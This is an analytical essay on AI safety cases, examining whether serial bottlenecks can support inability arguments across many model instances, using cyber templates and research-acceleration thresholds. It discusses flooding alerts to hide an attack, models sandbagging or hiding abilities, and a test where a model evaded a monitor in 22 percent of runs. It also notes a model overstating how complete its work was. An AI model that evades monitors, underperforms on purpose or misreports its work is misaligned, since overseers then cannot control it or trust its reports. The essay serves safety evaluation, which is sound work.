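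A large group can also hide an important alert among many minor ones. If an analyst can examine six alerts an hour, and only one of 600 reveals the attack, reaching it will take about 50 hours on average, nearly as long as Hugging Face took to cut off the agents in July. The attackers can keep working while the analyst goes through the queue. A DNA supplier, by contrast, can hold back orders until it has checked them, so a flood of orders would mainly delay legitimate customers, unless the supplier gave in to pressure and shortened its checks.

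Kutscher advises companies to treat routine malware alerts as high-priority signs that a second intrusion is coming. This makes sense when the handover takes 22 seconds, but it also gives analysts many more urgent alerts to examine. Companies could follow this advice only if most of the checking were automatic.

### Defenders with many agents

Defenders can divide alerts among AI agents, just as attackers can divide attempts. Ten agents that each work as fast as the analyst would reach the important alert in about 5 hours instead of 50, and a hundred would reach it in half an hour. But this shortens only the detection part of D + R, and the response has serial steps of its own.

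Suppose a company needs 12 hours to trace an intruder through its records, one hour to get a manager's approval to shut down the affected systems, and three hours to close the way in and make repairs. A hundred agents sharing the tracing perfectly would finish it in about seven minutes, but the whole response would still take just over four hours. Another thousand agents would save less than seven minutes more. The company would do better against an intruder who breaks out in 29 minutes by shortening the approval and finding a quicker way to contain the attack before making repairs.

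It could, for instance, authorise software in advance to disconnect any suspicious machine at once. Containment would then take seconds, and the repairs could wait. But the software would sometimes disconnect a machine doing legitimate work. A hospital might accept this for office laptops but not for intensive care monitors, where it would still want a person to decide.

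## Serial limits as a premise in inability arguments

A hospital that can disconnect an intruder within seconds is safer whatever AI model the intruder uses. But a company that releases a model can't count on every hospital to have such a defence, so it would rather show that the model isn't capable of serious harm even where defences are poor. This is an inability argument, and serial bottlenecks can look like a way to extend it from one instance of the model to thousands.

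### What an inability argument claims

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments for a model's safety into four types and explains them with the example of a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument is like pointing out that the robber is a baby. A control argument relies on the robber being in jail, a trustworthiness argument on the robber's honesty, and a deference argument on the head of security's word that the diamond is safe.

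An inability argument has to hold in any realistic setting, even if the model runs on unmonitored servers with substantial computing power. Those servers could run many instances of the model, so the argument must also cover large groups of instances, whether or not the developer has tested them.

To support the claim, a red team (people who play the attackers) lists ways to cause harm with the model. It then designs proxy tasks that are safe to test and that any model able to carry out the harmful plans could also do. The developer trains the model on examples of these tasks and shows that it still fails. The developer also has to argue that the model will stay incapable throughout the deployment window (the period the safety case covers) and that real attackers won't think of much better plans than the red team did.

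Clymer and colleagues consider this practical and potentially strong evidence, but expect it to stop working as models improve. A model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. They therefore want developers to show a margin of safety, for example by testing whether the model also fails much easier versions of each task.

Developers relied on inability arguments before they spelled them out. According to the AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is implicitly making one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would mostly rely on inability and that later ones would need other arguments, for which methods were not yet well established.

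### The cyber template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a detailed inability argument for cyberattacks. It starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks that claim into ones specific enough to test.

The developer begins by choosing risk models, each combining an attacker, a way of causing harm and a target. In the main example, an AI model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer concentrates on the easiest risk models, assuming that an AI model that can't enable those is unlikely to enable harder ones.

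For each risk model, the developer then selects proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a hidden string in a practice system. One set tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them. The developer also sets a threshold, which in the example is the performance of an apprentice in cybersecurity.

Finally, the developer measures whether the model can bring a non-expert up to that threshold. The tests may use agents working alone, agents with some human help, or people who consult the model. The developer must show that the testers drew out the model's full ability and that the model didn't deliberately underperform.

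Each step depends on a further claim, such as that the proxy tasks are adequate, and Goemans and colleagues list ways these claims could fail. None of the claims they spell out concerns how many instances the attacker runs. For further research, they call for a framework that covers larger and more frequent attacks as well as more skilled ones. A claim about the number of instances could be added to the template at several points.

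| Claim in the template | What it leaves open about numbers |
|---|---|
| The developer has chosen the right risk models | Whether they include one person running thousands of instances |
| The proxy tasks are adequate | Whether a group could succeed where one instance fails |
| The test setups are adequate | How many instances take part |
| Testers drew out the model's full ability | Whether more attempts or better teamwork would raise the score |
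| The separate risks add up to an acceptable total | How many attacks could run at once |

The number of instances can also change which risk model is easiest. For one instance, exploiting a known flaw may be easier than finding a new flaw in any of a thousand programs, but the search might be easier for a thousand instances.

### What an average score hides

Suppose a model solves two out of 100 challenges in a typical test. It might have a 2 percent chance of solving each challenge, or it might always solve the same two and never the others. With a thousand attempts at each challenge, it would almost certainly solve all 100 in the first case but still only two in the second. Both cases can produce the same score, so a test meant to cover many instances of a model has to report how often the model solves each challenge over repeated attempts.

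Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains a similar case. In one test, models had to predict how well various RNA sequences would perform an unknown function. Mythos 5.1's eight attempts scored, on average, above the 90th percentile of the 57 people who had taken the test, and one attempt beat all of them. Anthropic's benchmarks use the average, but someone with a thousand instances could use the best attempt if they could tell which it was. Identifying it would require the correct values, which the models did not have. In a real project, someone would have to go back to the laboratory to measure them, and that slow step would limit how much the extra attempts could help.

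Clymer and colleagues discuss large groups separately from single systems. They suggest that developers measure how the quality of a model's work on a dangerous problem changes as the number of instances rises to 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. They also warn that standard tests may be impractical for thousands of instances, and that models might hide their abilities as the group grows.

### The serial argument

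A developer that can't test thousands of instances might try to rule out the danger by reasoning instead. The full argument has four premises.

1. Every route to the harm has steps that more instances cannot shorten.
2. These steps take at least a time T.
3. T will hold for as long as the safety case is valid.
4. T is too long for the people attempting the harm, or long enough for others to stop them.

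The conclusion is that running more instances does not make the model dangerous.

If T(N) is the completion time with N instances, the first three premises together amount to

T(N) ≥ T for every N

This inequality concerns only time. It holds for a project that one instance would never finish but a thousand instances would finish in exactly T.

### Routes that nobody listed

The premise that every route has such steps covers routes the red team never thought of, so listing more routes can't prove it. A developer could instead look for a step that no route can avoid. For example, any way of baking a risen loaf needs risen dough, and dough takes two hours to rise.

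But a baker who buys dough that has already risen skips the two-hour wait. The premise must therefore be about the work that remains after the attacker has bought, stolen or hired whatever is available. Criminals who break into networks already buy the first stage of an intrusion from other groups, as the figures on handovers show.

The best reply is to have someone else try to disprove the claimed serial limit. Clymer and colleagues recommend that an independent expert team write a "risk case" alongside the developer's safety case and argue that the system is dangerous. Such a team could look for a faster route or a supplier who already sells what the slow step produces.

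Even a good search leaves some doubt, and a small doubt can be enough to exceed an acceptable level of risk. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1 percent as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. Suppose reviewers see a 5 percent chance that a much faster route exists, and a 10 percent chance that, if it does, someone will find it and complete the project during the deployment window. That alone is a risk of 0.5 percent, five times the 0.1 percent example.

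### An estimate passed off as a lower bound

When experts say that a project takes two years, they usually mean that past projects took about that long. This is evidence of the typical duration, but T has to be the minimum. A completed project shows only that the minimum is no longer than the time it took, so no number of slow projects can show that a fast one is impossible. For example, the protein project with GPT-5 took six months, though its six rounds of reactions could have run in five days.

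A developer can answer this by being as cautious as the IAEA is with conversion times and including only steps with a known physical limit, such as cell growth, in T.

The developer also needs to state how uncertain T is. Suppose experts' best estimate of the minimum is 12 months, and they think it is equally likely to be shorter or longer. Then a claim that the project takes "at least 12 months" has a 50 percent chance of being false. If they see a 10 percent chance that the minimum is below 4 months, a developer who wants to be 90 percent confident can claim only that the project takes at least 4 months. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats claims as either true or false, and suggest attaching probabilities to them.

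### How long T stays valid

T may be correct when the developer calculates it but wrong six months later, because faster inference, laboratory automation or better predictions have shortened some of the steps.

In reply, a developer can limit the claim to a fixed period and use the lowest value T is likely to reach in that time. If automation halves T every year, a one-year safety case that starts with a T of 12 months should use 6 months.

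The cyber template includes a way to handle changes during that period, although Goemans and colleagues designed it for new kinds of attack. The developer monitors the model's use and the wider threat, revises the safety case when something relevant changes, and can quickly take the model offline. Goemans and colleagues note that harm may happen faster than the developer can respond, and that a company has strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

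None of this works for an open-weight model, because the developer can't take back copies that people have downloaded. A claim about such a model would have to stay true for as long as people might use it, even with faster chips and better laboratory equipment than exist today. Few estimates of T could meet that standard unless they rested on physical limits that no quicker method could avoid.

### Patient attackers and work already done

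Even a correct and lasting T doesn't show that anyone is safe. A five-year delay might discourage a criminal group that needs to make money this month, but a state may be willing to work on a weapon for that long. A developer can answer this objection by naming the attacker, as the risk models in the cyber template do, and giving evidence of how long that attacker would persist.

Attackers may also have started before the model came out. Write a for the part of T they have already completed and H for how long they are willing to continue. The delay defeats them only if

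T − a > H

Regularly renewing a safety case can hide this problem. Suppose T is nine months and the developer renews the case every six months. In each version, the developer correctly states that nobody who starts on the renewal date can finish before the next renewal. But an attacker who started when the model was first released finishes three months into the second period. The developer has to count from the earliest date someone could have started.

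If the argument relies on others to stop the attacker, the part of T after the first detectable step has to be longer than the total time needed to detect the project and respond. The number of simultaneous projects matters too. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of stopping each project before it finishes, the chance that at least one of 20 independent projects gets through is 88 percent. More instances can't shorten any of these projects, but they can help people run more of them.

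### From delay to inability

The first three premises therefore establish only a delay. To argue from this delay to safety, a developer needs separate evidence about how long attackers will persist or how quickly defenders can respond, which tests of the model do not provide.

Relying on defenders also changes the type of argument. By Clymer and colleagues' definition, an inability argument must hold in any realistic setting. If a project is safe only because a supplier will refuse an order or an inspector will notice a building, the model may well be capable of the harm. The argument is then closer to a control argument, even though the developer doesn't operate the controls. Evidence of how often suppliers catch dangerous orders would matter more than another test of the model.

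### The twofold threshold

Anthropic's rules for catastrophic risks include a threshold for automated AI research. According to the September system card, a model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to the automation of research. To judge whether the acceleration is dramatic, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

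Someone could use the serial argument here, though Anthropic doesn't. Suppose 60 of every 100 hours of research are spent waiting for experiments, and AI can speed up only the other 40. Even with unlimited AI labour, the work would still take 60 hours, so research could go at most 100/60, or about 1.67, times as fast. On that assumption, no number of AI instances could cross the threshold.

The argument fails if AI can shorten the wait. If AI researchers choose better experiments and make the same progress in half the experimental time, 30 hours of waiting remain and the ceiling rises to 3.3. AI then only has to do the rest of the work twice as fast to reach the threshold.

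| Hours of waiting left, out of 60 | Speedup if other work is twice as fast | Four times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.25 | 1.43 | 1.67 |
| 50 | 1.43 | 1.67 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 1.67 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

The 60 hours are an invented figure, and nobody knows how far AI could reduce them. The five researchers Forethought interviewed gave estimates from 5 percent faster to ten times faster for the experimental part of a project. Applied to the 60 hours, those estimates put the ceiling between 1.75 and about 17.

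The direct effect of new chips doesn't count towards the threshold, because it isn't due to AI labour, but new chips can increase the acceleration that does count. Suppose chips alone halve the wait. The work then takes 70 hours without AI and 30 hours with unlimited AI labour, so AI makes it 2.3 times as fast.

The 60-hour wait must also limit the whole company. The threshold is about the pace of progress, which depends on both how many projects the company finishes and how long each takes. If some of its chips are idle while a team waits for a result, AI staff could use them for other experiments. The ceiling of 1.67 applies only when the chips are fully occupied or when each experiment depends on the previous one.

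### Productivity and pace

In July 2026 METR (2026) guessed that Anthropic's research would reach twice its former pace when AI made individual researchers about 3.5 times as productive. By Amdahl's formula, that corresponds to 30 percent of the work getting no faster:

1/(0.3 + 0.7/3.5) = 2

Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview. If 30 percent of the work were unaffected, that gain would make research 2.1 times as fast, which is above the threshold. Anthropic put the overall effect at less than twofold. Both figures can be right only if more than a third of the work got no faster.

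METR suspects that the staff overestimated their gains. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses what the figure could mean. It could mean that Anthropic would value AI help as much as having its staff do four hours of work in every hour without AI. Employees may have meant something weaker, such as finishing certain tasks four times as fast. METR points to similar problems with measures of code. For example, AI may write longer code for the same purpose, or mostly speed up the writing of low-value code that nobody would otherwise have written.

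### Anthropic's finding in September 2026

In the September system card, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 does not cross the threshold. It gave most weight to its staff's experience of using the model extensively in their daily work. The model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. It often stated guesses as facts, overstated how complete its work was and failed to verify important claims.

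Anthropic also used an internal test called CoBench, which gives a model the company's code, logs and messages as they stood on a past date. The model has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

These results are better evidence about whether the model can replace researchers than about whether AI has accelerated research, since a model that makes many mistakes might still save its users a lot of time. For the second question, Anthropic relied on two other kinds of evidence.

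On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Mythos 5.1 is above the long-term trend by about the same margin as other recent models of its class. Anthropic reads this as a single jump that came with Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate. However, the index would be slow to show a change in pace. Mythos 5.1 scores 162, with a 95 percent range of 158 to 169. If the index normally rises by 15 points a year, doubling the pace would add only 5 extra points in four months, which is within that range. Comparisons between models may be more precise than the range suggests, because the models share many benchmarks.

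The other was a set of internal measures, which did not show a sustained doubling attributable to AI. Anthropic withheld many of them from the public as sensitive, so outsiders can't check them. It did give METR some monitoring results for the review of an earlier report, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes. Anthropic warns that its measures lag behind events and might miss a very recent acceleration. In August it had also reported less confidence than before, because models had become too capable for its most concrete tests and it saw early signs of a possible acceleration.

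METR tested Mythos 5.1 over ten business days. The model did particularly well at making a small language model more efficient to train, where feedback is quick and clear. It was below expert level on two tasks that needed more judgement. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks, but would still noticeably speed up researchers. METR did not aim to check whether Anthropic had applied its threshold correctly.

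Anthropic's case therefore rests on what it has observed and makes no claim about a ceiling. That makes it more convincing about the present than an argument from an assumed 60 percent would be. It gives less reason for confidence about the next model, because finding that research hasn't doubled in speed doesn't show that it can't.

### How far capability findings have narrowed the argument

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level of cyber capability. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI can no longer base a safety case for this model on a general lack of cyber ability, so it has to argue that its restrictions work.

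Anthropic has done something similar in biology and chemistry. It treats Mythos 5.1 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and applies the safeguards for that level, though it isn't certain the model has reached it. It still makes an inability claim about novel weapons, arguing that the model can't replace the few leading experts such a project would need. When Anthropic made the same claim for Mythos 5 in June, it called the judgment "much less clear" than for earlier models.

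Anthropic bases this claim on weaknesses in the model's work, such as poor strategic judgement and a lack of original ideas. Although it describes the path to such weapons as full of bottlenecks, it does not argue that the work would take too long. One of the weaknesses does suggest that extra copies would add little, because testers found that Mythos 5.1 tended to arrive at the same design however they prompted it. A later model may have more varied ideas.

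Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in the lower of two cyber risk tiers and says the model is getting closer to the upper one, which covers fully autonomous operations with new kinds of attack. The AI Security Institute advises that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach a threshold, because small errors in the tests or the threshold then matter more.

Inability claims can still be part of other arguments. A developer that relies on monitoring, for instance, has to show that the model can't evade it. In one test, Mythos 5.1 completed a hidden task undetected in 22 percent of runs when it could not reason before acting, and in 13.9 percent when it could. The chance of evasion also grows with the number of instances. At 22 percent per attempt, ten independent attempts have a 92 percent chance of at least one undetected success, though if the monitor catches one of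 the others, the developer might investigate them all.

For the leading models, narrower claims about particular abilities have replaced the broad claim that a model is too weak to cause serious harm. The broad claim is still reasonable for much weaker models. As it becomes harder to use, developers may be tempted to argue that a model is capable but that the work would take too long. That argument depends mostly on how patient attackers are and how fast defenders act, and model tests provide no evidence about either.

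### What a defensible claim must state

A claim about serial limits can still belong in a safety case if reviewers can see what would make it false. For example, a developer who claims that AI labour can't double the pace of its research in the next six months could state the claim like this.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Routes | More AI staff, faster inference, better choice of experiments, smaller experiments, more efficient algorithms |
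| Minimum time and its uncertainty | Waiting takes at least 55 of every 100 hours, with a 5 percent chance that the true minimum is lower |
| Expiry conditions | After six months, when a new model arrives, or as soon as the average wait falls below 55 hours |
| Tests with many instances | Progress of groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents on the same research problems |

With 55 hours of waiting, the ceiling is 1.82, so the developer has a margin of five hours before a doubling becomes possible.

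For a weapons project or an intrusion, the minimum would be a length of time. The list of routes would also have to name the attacker, the steps they could buy, and the steps they might already have finished. The claim would need separate evidence that the delay is long enough. The expiry conditions should cover changes outside the developer's control, such as a supplier starting to sell a slow step as a service.

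Tests of large groups should record how often a group succeeds as well as how quickly, because extra instances can make a project possible without shortening its slowest steps. The agents should have the best available tools for working together. Otherwise the test may measure poor organisation, as in the coding experiments where self-organising teams were slower than a single agent. Clymer and colleagues suggest examining a random sample of the models' output, which could reveal extreme cases of models holding back.

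Even a developer that can afford to test 1,000 agents may have to make a claim about 100,000. If results stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 1,000 agents, and the developer can explain why, that is some evidence that larger groups won't do better. If results were still improving at 1,000, the test doesn't support a claim that more agents won't help.
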